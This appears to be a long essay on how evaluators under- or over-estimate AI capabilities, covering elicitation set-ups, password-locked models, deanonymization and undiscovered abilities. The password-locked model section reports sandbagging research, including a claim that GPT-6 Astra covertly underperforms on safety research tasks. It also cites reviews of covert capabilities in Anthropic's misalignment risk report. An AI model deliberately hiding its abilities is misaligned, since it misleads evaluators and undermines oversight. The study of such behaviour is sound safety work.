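An evaluator can also help a model too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to all users but rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. If a programmer builds the rules of the games into the harness, part of the score reflects the programmer's work. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code, and treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

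### Obstacles that are not part of the ability

A student who fails to solve a problem in their head may solve it with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the missing pen and paper an auxiliary factor, meaning something that lowers performance without being part of the ability under test. They call ignoring such factors "auxiliary oversight". In their view, researchers readily suspect that a language model has succeeded without real ability, but rarely consider that it may have failed despite having the ability.

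In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement in English. The researcher can show it two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better English. The model has to answer 1 or 2.

The researcher can also leave out the question and read off how probable the model finds each sentence. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives its successive fragments *w*:

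P(sentence) = P(*w*₁) · P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) · P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) · …

Evaluators can test a model's grammar by asking it to judge sentences, or by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. When Hu and Frank compared the two methods, the probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question takes the extra skill of making judgements about sentences. A model can lack this skill and still follow the rules of grammar in what it writes, much as many fluent speakers could not explain the rules they follow.

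In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking the question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), before post-training | 80.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B), before post-training | 85.6% | 84.4% |
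| Gemma 4 (31B), after post-training | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. An evaluator who tested Llama 3 only by asking it questions would conclude that it knew almost no grammar. Comparing probabilities alone, however, would lead the evaluator to underrate the post-trained Gemma 4. Neither method is always better, so the evaluator has to try both.

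Chen and Jumelet's experiment also gives some indication of how much knowing the subject helps. They put a short introduction before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German", either in English or in the language being tested. Across the largest base models (models before post-training), the English introduction raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 83.6%, and the native one raised it to 84.0%, so most of the average gain required no knowledge of the language. The native introductions helped more in languages with little text online, which an evaluator is least likely to know. Even for these languages, Chen and Jumelet had one AI model translate most of the introductions and another check the translations.

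Another auxiliary factor is the amount of computation. An ordinary language model does a limited amount of work for each fragment of text it produces, and some problems take more steps than this allows. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation and something to build on. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything. It was given a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, and had to fill in what was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. An evaluator can allow more repetitions without knowing anything about lamps, but has to pay for the extra computation.

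More reasoning does not always help. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none, so an evaluator has to try several levels.

One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept interfering with it until further training removed them. Researchers found the method by examining the networks' internal workings, as the test scores did not reveal it.

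An evaluator who takes this approach could explain away any failure as the effect of an auxiliary factor. To prevent this, Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor actually lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can still disagree about which factors are separate. Models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). When Lewis and Mitchell put the alphabet in a new order, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool such as a program interpreter.

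Whether to provide the tool depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The tool makes the test fairer if the aim is to find out whether the model can see that both puzzles move the last letter two places, because it removes the distraction of counting. But if the aim is to find out whether the model can solve such puzzles unaided, the tool would do part of what is being tested. The evaluator needs some understanding of analogies to decide this, but needs no skill at solving them.

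Even a perfect score may not convince an evaluator who expects the model to work as people do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any substantial difference from human methods as proof that the model lacks the real ability. They give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. This model can add because its method works for new sums, unlike a model that has memorised a huge table of sums and answers and would fail on any sum outside it.

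Millière and Rathkopf consider human abilities a reasonable place to start looking, but they reject the argument that, because humans are the only clear example of thinking with language, human methods are the proper standard. If human methods become part of the definition of an ability, they argue, no experiment could ever show that a model has it. An evaluator can avoid this problem without understanding the model's method by testing the model on sums it is very unlikely to have seen.

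### Out-of-date models and missing details

The set-up can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 finding by METR that on some AI agent tasks, changes in elicitation mattered much more than changes in model version. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which treats any benchmark result as a snapshot, meaningful only alongside results from other models and set-ups.

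*Frontier Lag* measures how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones. It identified 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that test language models, and could place 12,668 of them on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median gap is growing by about four points a year.

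The size of the gap is uncertain because the audit had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full report them. Among 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. The difference may arise because the estimated dates are too late, or because researchers who report dates are also more careful to test recent models.

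Readers often cannot tell how well a paper's tests elicited a model's abilities. The audit *Frontier Lag* found that, among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts say whether reasoning was switched on. It also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. In its imaginary example, doctors test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and report that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis.

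The doctors in this example know medicine but lack a better model and set-up. The audit could not establish why researchers choose the models they do. Possible reasons are slow publication, cost, limited access and not knowing how much the settings matter. The audit did not include repeat tests with better models, so it does not show how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

### How small losses combine

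Several modest weaknesses in a set-up can add up to a large gap. If each of nine factors, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning time, preserves 95% of what the model could do, and their effects are independent, the share that remains is:

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

If each factor preserves 90% of performance, together they preserve 39%. In a worked example based partly on published scores, *Frontier Lag* calculates that only about 12% of the best performance remains. The largest loss comes from the scaffold, the software around the model, which preserves 53%. But some of the comparisons behind these factors changed the model as well as the setting, so the example overstates the effect of the settings alone.

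The factors may also depend on each other, sometimes strongly, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. With the adapted harness, cutting the reasoning effort from maximum to low preserved 99% of the score. At maximum effort, switching from the adapted harness to the standard one preserved 64%. If the two effects were independent, making both changes should have preserved about 63% of the original score, giving a score of 62%, but the actual score was 17.5%.

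One explanation is that a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has little need to think hard on each move, unlike one that has to start afresh every time. The adapted scores were also too close to 100% to show much difference between levels of effort. An evaluator who tests one setting at a time, with all the others at their best, could therefore conclude that no setting matters much and end up with a combination that hides most of the model's ability.

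### Novices who did worse than the models they used

A model can also seem less capable than it is because of how people use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written questions for two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, usually did one coding task each. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

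Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This figure is probably an odds ratio, since the range they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for one. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and much clearer than in the laboratory trial, where participants also had to work with their hands.

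The table shows average scores on five of the problem sets. A dash means Zhang and colleagues did not have the figure or do not discuss it.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
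| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |

On most of the tests with figures for all groups, the best model alone did better than novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, these novices scored about half as much as the models alone. Lack of prompting skill is unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers gave the models only the question and possible answers on these tests, without worked examples. Novices could have done the same and copied the reply.

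About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to perform better. So some novices probably replaced right answers with wrong ones because they knew too little biology to tell the difference, as expected from the argument from metacognition. But the study did not isolate this cause. Participants may also have relied on weaker models, and most of those doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers.

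Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended problems. However, a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, which might explain part of their advantage.

The comparison with experts is also limited, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The higher scores of novices with AI therefore do not show that they were as competent as experts.

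The novices were also overconfident. When participants with AI were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. If an organisation relied on such users to find out what a model can do, the users would often underestimate the model and be too confident in their estimates.

### Models with a known hidden ability

In most evaluations, nobody knows how much of a model's ability is left to find. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it does not. Then they try to recover the ability without the password and compare the result with the model's performance with it.

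*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) focuses on two kinds of further training. In one, the evaluator trains the model on good solutions. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the evaluator rewards the good ones. Other experiments have used prompts, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply) and activation steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs).

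| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Training on demonstrations | A small number of high-quality solutions | Often the full ability |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to judge the model's answers | Often high performance, but less reliably |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A few solutions | Much of the ability on multiple-choice questions |
| Prefilling | A suitable opening for the reply | Part of the ability |
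| Activation steering | Access to the model's internal activity | Little |

Some password locks are harder to get around than others. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to change its internal activity, as well as its answers, when the password is missing. Prompting models locked this way still worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but it failed on programming tasks, where only further training recovered the ability.

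The two most effective methods in the table require skills that an evaluator may lack. An evaluator can provide demonstrations only by doing the task or finding someone who can, and can reward good answers only by recognising them. With these methods, a lack of domain knowledge could cause evaluators to miss an ability.

But they may not need much of it. Demonstrations often worked even when they covered only part of the subject. If this also holds for abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden, an evaluator could train a model on problems people can solve and then test it on harder ones. Where a computer can check the answers, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning without being able to solve the problems or judge the answers.

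Fine-tuning can also create an ability instead of revealing one. In the interview *Intelligence Testing*, Sam Bowman and Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic discuss testing whether a model can write convincing phishing emails. If the model is fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples, it might merely reproduce the template it has seen, which would be little evidence of what it could do before. After only a handful, it might still do badly even if a little more training would bring out an ability it already has. Bowman and Schiefer don't give a number of examples that separates the two cases.

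They also think that the people best able to elicit abilities from a company's models work at that company. Schiefer prompted Claude quite differently from GPT-3 and GPT-4, using intuitions from long practice. Outside evaluators can therefore know a subject better than the developer and still elicit less from the model, because they have had less practice with it and may not have the access needed to fine-tune it.

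The password results may not apply to ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a team tried to detect models that were hiding abilities, warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than other causes of poor performance. The team tested only ten models, on tasks with clear right answers. Several other detection techniques looked promising, but the team tried them only after learning which models were hiding something. A model may also underperform deliberately without being trained to, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, and then even a good set-up can give too low a score.

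### What a failed test proves

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Ten failures rule out success rates above about 26% (the approximation gives 30%, since it is rough for so few attempts). A hundred failures rule out rates above 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above 0.3%.

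An ability can be useful even if the model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a kind of problem once in 200 attempts, an evaluator who tries it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing only failures. Someone who can check solutions automatically and runs the model 2,000 times is almost certain to get at least one correct solution. Before reporting that an ability is absent, an evaluator has to consider how many attempts a determined user could make.

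The limit of 3/*n* also applies only to the set-up in which the model failed. On the ARC-AGI-3 game that GPT-5.6 Sol later completed, a thousand failures with the official harness would have shown only that the model almost never succeeds with that harness.

What an evaluator learns from a series of set-ups is a lower bound:

ability ≥ the highest true success rate in any fair set-up tried

Trying another set-up can raise this bound but never lower it. Bowman said he would be "not very" confident that a model lacked an ability if his team had tried hard to elicit it and failed. He thought such efforts justified some confidence, but said elicitation is a large project and easy to get wrong.

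Errors in elicitation therefore tend to run in the direction premise 5 predicts. But the main reason is that there are many ways to run a model badly, which is a problem for experts in the subject as well as for people who know nothing about it.

Picking the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time in each of 20 set-ups, and the evaluator tests each one on 100 fresh questions. Chance moves each score by about five points, so the highest of the 20 will average around 59%. That set-up will seem nine points better than it is. The evaluator can remove this bias by testing the set-up again on new questions.

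### The risk assessment of Anthropic's models

To show that its models are safe, a developer may have to argue that they lack an ability. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes such an argument about misalignment, in which models pursue harmful aims of their own. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to act without being noticed. The company lists as one limitation of the argument that these abilities may be stronger than it believes.

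METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. For the part on automating AI research, Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and even with good access it could not say for certain whether they had.

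METR reviewed the part on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the models have abilities that nobody has yet elicited, METR's main reason for agreeing is weaker, and the conclusion depends more on the safeguards, in which METR had less confidence.

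## Abilities that nobody thought to test

Better prompts and tools help only with abilities that an evaluator has decided to look for. If nobody thinks of an ability, nobody tests for it, and there is no low score to make anyone suspicious. Biologists had a similar problem with bats, which find their way in the dark by listening for echoes of their own calls. Most of these calls are too high-pitched for people to hear, and almost 150 years passed between the first good experiments on how bats navigate and proof that they use echoes.

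### How people discovered echolocation

In the 1790s the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani noticed that bats avoided obstacles in complete darkness, where even owls failed, according to the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar*. An early encyclopaedia entry, *Vespertilio*, reports that he then pasted the bats' eyes shut, and later blinded them, and that they flew as well as ever. He supposed that bats had some sense that humans lack.

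Louis Jurine repeated the work in Geneva with willow twigs hung six inches apart. Blinded bats flew between the twigs without touching them. But Jurine's *Experiments on bats deprived of sight* (1798) reports that when he also filled a bat's ears, it hit the ceiling and the twigs. Spallanzani suspected that the ear plugs merely distressed the animals, so he made plugs with tiny brass tubes that let sound through. According to the University of Bristol, this let him compare plugged bats that could hear with plugged bats that could not. The two men concluded that bats avoid obstacles by hearing.

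Georges Cuvier, the leading naturalist of the time, ridiculed the idea that bats navigate by hearing and proposed that they use an advanced sense of touch. He had no evidence, and Spallanzani had already found that bats coated in varnish and flour paste still flew skilfully. Even so, Cuvier's view prevailed for over a century, partly because of his authority and partly because hearing seemed to make no sense as an explanation, since bats fly almost silently to human ears. According to Acoustics Today (2017), early researchers knew nothing of ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear, so they did not consider that the bat itself might be making a signal. Gross (2005) reports in *Donald R. Griffin* that Spallanzani did wonder whether sounds from the wings or body might bounce off objects, which would mean he had the idea of an echo but knew of no suitable sound.

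Other people had useful clues. The explorer Alexander von Humboldt heard oilbirds clicking as they flew around a dark Venezuelan cave. Oilbirds also navigate by echoes, and *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets* suggests that a letter from Humboldt might have solved Spallanzani's puzzle. In 1912 the inventor Hiram Maxim proposed that bats use echoes of their low-pitched wing beats. Hamilton Hartridge pointed out in 1920 that small obstacles hardly reflect low sounds, and suggested that bats use very high ones. Nobody could check this until the Harvard physicist George Pierce built an ultrasound detector.

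Donald Griffin, then a Harvard undergraduate, took his bats to Pierce because two fellow students suggested it. Griffin (1998), in *Donald R. Griffin*, wrote that without those students he might never have heard of Pierce. The detector picked up a stream of ultrasound from active bats, but rarely detected any from bats flying around the room. Pierce and Griffin therefore suggested in 1938 that the sounds might be for communication. They later turned out to have aimed the detector badly, because it worked reliably only when they pointed it straight at an approaching bat.

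Griffin then worked with another student, Robert Galambos. They hung a row of wires across a room, counted how often bats hit them, and found that the bats needed both to call and to hear to find their way. *Early milestones in the understanding of echolocation in bats* (Grinnell, 2018) describes how bats with sealed mouths became completely disoriented, like bats with plugged ears, until the seal cracked even slightly.

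Griffin and Galambos could not hear the bats' calls or navigate by them, but they could block each part of the process and count collisions. The detector made their case much stronger but was not indispensable. Sven Dijkgraaf, working without one in the German-occupied Netherlands, noticed faint ticks as bats flew past and independently reached the same conclusion. Coming up with the idea that bats might be listening to themselves seems to have been harder than finding a way to test it.

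Many scientists found the result hard to believe. One distinguished physiologist seized Galambos by the shoulders and told him he couldn't really mean it, according to Scientific American's *What Bats, Bombs and Sharks Taught Us about Hearing*. A film and visits to the laboratory soon persuaded the sceptics.

Even Griffin, who knew more about echolocation than almost anyone, took another decade to discover that bats use it mainly to hunt. He had thought of it as a collision warning system and assumed that insects were too small to return a useful echo. He learned otherwise in 1951, when he took better microphones outdoors. He later wrote that "our scientific imaginations had simply failed to consider" that bats might hunt this way. The hearing expert Georg von Békésy told him that studying other kinds of bat would be a waste of time, but Griffin went to Panama and found that their calls varied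 enormously.

People had known since the 1790s that bats could fly in the dark, but without the right explanation they had no reason to test for related abilities. Evaluators of AI models can be in this position too, but they can also fail to notice the ability itself.

### Chess from a list of moves

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for continuing text. Within days, users found that it could play chess. Slatton (2023) had earlier reported that GPT could not, after GPT-4 lost badly to a very weak chess program despite long instructions and descriptions of the board. Slatton gave the new model only a list of the moves so far, in the notation that chess databases use, and it continued the list with its own move.

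Slatton estimated the model's chess strength at about 1800 Elo, well above a casual player's. Another user had it play 150 games against the chess program Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 or so moves were legal. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the model to a chess website and lost to the model. Because the rules of chess determine who wins, a casual player could establish that the model was the stronger player.

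The rating applies to ordinary games. When Carlini gave the model chess puzzles with an absurd but legal sequence of moves leading to the same position, it did only about half as well. When its opponent opened with a joke move that exposes the king, it copied the move. The model was predicting how a game record would continue, which usually means playing well, but not always. An evaluator who tested it only with sensible openings would have overestimated its ability in strange positions.

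Chess is also a doubtful example of an ability that nobody had thought of. Slatton's thread mentions an earlier claim of 1800 Elo for GPT-4 and a chess test that someone had added to OpenAI's public collection six months before. Willison (2024) notes that OpenAI had put chess games in GPT-4's training data, so the company may already have known about the ability that surprised outsiders.

Current models play better, and they do so in a chat format. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's own small model, which connects a language model to a chess engine's network, reaches 2697. The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale. The 2023 estimate came from a different set of games, so it may not be comparable with these ratings.

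### Authors, personal traits and places

Some users discovered another ability by accident. The engineer Eric Drexler was reportedly drafting text with a version of GPT-4 without chat training when the model began generating repeated statements that he was the author.

The journalist Kelsey Piper deliberately tested for this by showing each new model pieces of her own unpublished writing and asking who had written them. Earlier models gave flattering wrong answers. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished political column, and that a friend got the same result on another computer. Piper says in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026) that the model also recognised her writing from high school and in genres she had never published in.

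The columnist Megan McArdle got the same result with 1,132 words of an unpublished novel, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) found that the model also identified a much less famous writer, even though it answered in a separate chat that it knew nothing about him. An evaluator who relied on asking the model would have missed the ability.

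These writers did not need to recognise a stranger's prose themselves, because they already knew who had written the text. With thousands of possible authors, a correct name is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so a few successes are good evidence that the ability exists. They are poor evidence of how often it works, because people whom the model fails to identify have less reason to write about it. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

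*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) measures performance on a related task, matching online accounts that belong to the same person. Its best method found up to 68% of the matches while keeping 90% of its claimed matches correct. Older methods found almost none at that level of precision. Much of the evidence comes from what people write about, such as their job or city, so the result does not isolate the ability to recognise style.

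Staab and colleagues showed that language models can also use indirect clues to infer the age, location and occupation of people they can't name, as *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) summarises. For example, someone who mentions a local name for a road junction may give away their city. In a test on 520 Reddit profiles, the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People produced the reference answers by reading the same profiles and searching the web, so the evaluators had the ability themselves, but the models were much faster and cheaper. In a newer benchmark, *InferPriv* (2026), a model gets a single message and up to three guesses at a private trait.

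Ordinary users struggle to foresee such inferences. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 people judged what a model could infer from short texts, and did only slightly better than chance. Evaluators face a similar problem, since someone who doesn't notice what can be inferred from a text is unlikely to test whether a model can infer it.

Soon after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it became popular for working out where photographs were taken. Users uploaded holiday pictures without captions, and the model reasoned from plants, road markings and buildings. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, played five rounds against it and lost, scoring about 22,000 points to its 23,000 out of a possible 25,000. Five rounds are too few to show which was better. Patterson's skill helped him judge the model's reasoning, but anyone who knew where a picture was taken could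 have measured the error in the model's guess on a map.

In all these cases, people could check the result easily once they had thought of the test. Their success therefore doesn't show that users would notice an ability whose results are hard to check.

### Searching without a particular ability in mind

Evaluators can search more systematically by having one model invent tests for another. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a "scientist" model proposes open-ended tasks, a "subject" model attempts them, and a model scores the attempts. The same model can serve as both scientist and subject. Trials with GPT, Claude and Llama models revealed thousands of abilities, along with surprising failures.

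To validate the scores, Lu, Hu and Clune asked people to assess the results, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely. This is good evidence that the scores are accurate on tasks that people can judge. On harder tasks, people and the scoring model might accept the same plausible mistake. The agreement is also no evidence about tasks that the scientist never proposed.

A scientist model's training may cover many more subjects than any evaluation team knows, so it can propose tests that the team would not. But it still has to think of the task and describe it in words. If the scientist and subject are the same model, it may have an ability that it does not list, much as Claude recognised Stevens's writing while claiming not to know him. Using several unrelated models as scientists would help, unless they have all learned the same ideas about what AI can do from similar training data.

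When large numbers of people use a model freely, they put it in situations that no test designer would plan. Suppose that one conversation in a million would reveal an ability. A team that holds 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while users who hold ten million are almost certain to. But users ask for what interests them, and they may not notice the ability if they assume that a correct but unexpected answer is made up. Someone then has to repeat the observation carefully to confirm it, as Piper's friend and the chess players did. If the ability is dangerous, finding it after release may be too late.

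Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a small model trained only on records of chess games. Nobody had shown it a board, but the researchers used simple statistical tools to read the positions of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from its internal activity. To check that the model used the skill estimate, they altered it during games against Stockfish. Raising the estimate made the model win up to 2.6 times as often.

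This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, for the same reason that sealing a bat's mouth was. But the researchers had to decide to look for the board and the players' skill. Reading a quantity from internal activity this way requires examples labelled with that quantity, so the method can't detect anything that the people choosing the labels didn't think of.

Work on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, depended less on such choices. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that affected its play, and kept those that another program could learn and that were rare in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the patterns and got better at solving similar ones. People thus learned to use ideas that none of them had proposed. The method relied on chess having a clear measure of good play, and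 on pupils already skilled enough to learn from examples. It would also have discarded any pattern that could not be taught.

### Counting the abilities that remain

Somebody eventually found every ability described in this section. These cases prove that evaluators sometimes miss abilities, but we can't tell from them how many are still undiscovered. The abilities found so far are also likely to be the ones that were easier to find. Users found the chess ability within days, but an ability that takes ten years to notice could not yet be on any list of language-model discoveries.

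The list is just as poor a guide to the direction of evaluators' errors, because a surprising ability usually gets more attention than the absence of an expected one. Counting only discoveries would therefore seem to support premise 5, that evaluators err mostly by missing abilities, even if they just as often credited models with abilities the models lacked.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not caught, and evaluators could borrow it. Suppose that two teams search a model independently. One finds *n*₁ abilities, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. If every ability is equally easy to find, the estimated total is:

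*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If the teams find 40 and 30 abilities and 20 are on both lists, the estimate is 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. But both teams will tend to find the more conspicuous abilities, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Abilities that neither team could have imagined do not affect the calculation, so the estimate would be 60 whether there were none of them or 500.

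Researchers could also train an unusual ability into a model and test whether a search finds it when the searchers don't know what to look for. Repeating this with many planted abilities would measure how often the search succeeds. That success rate would apply to abilities like the planted ones, which somebody had to think of first.
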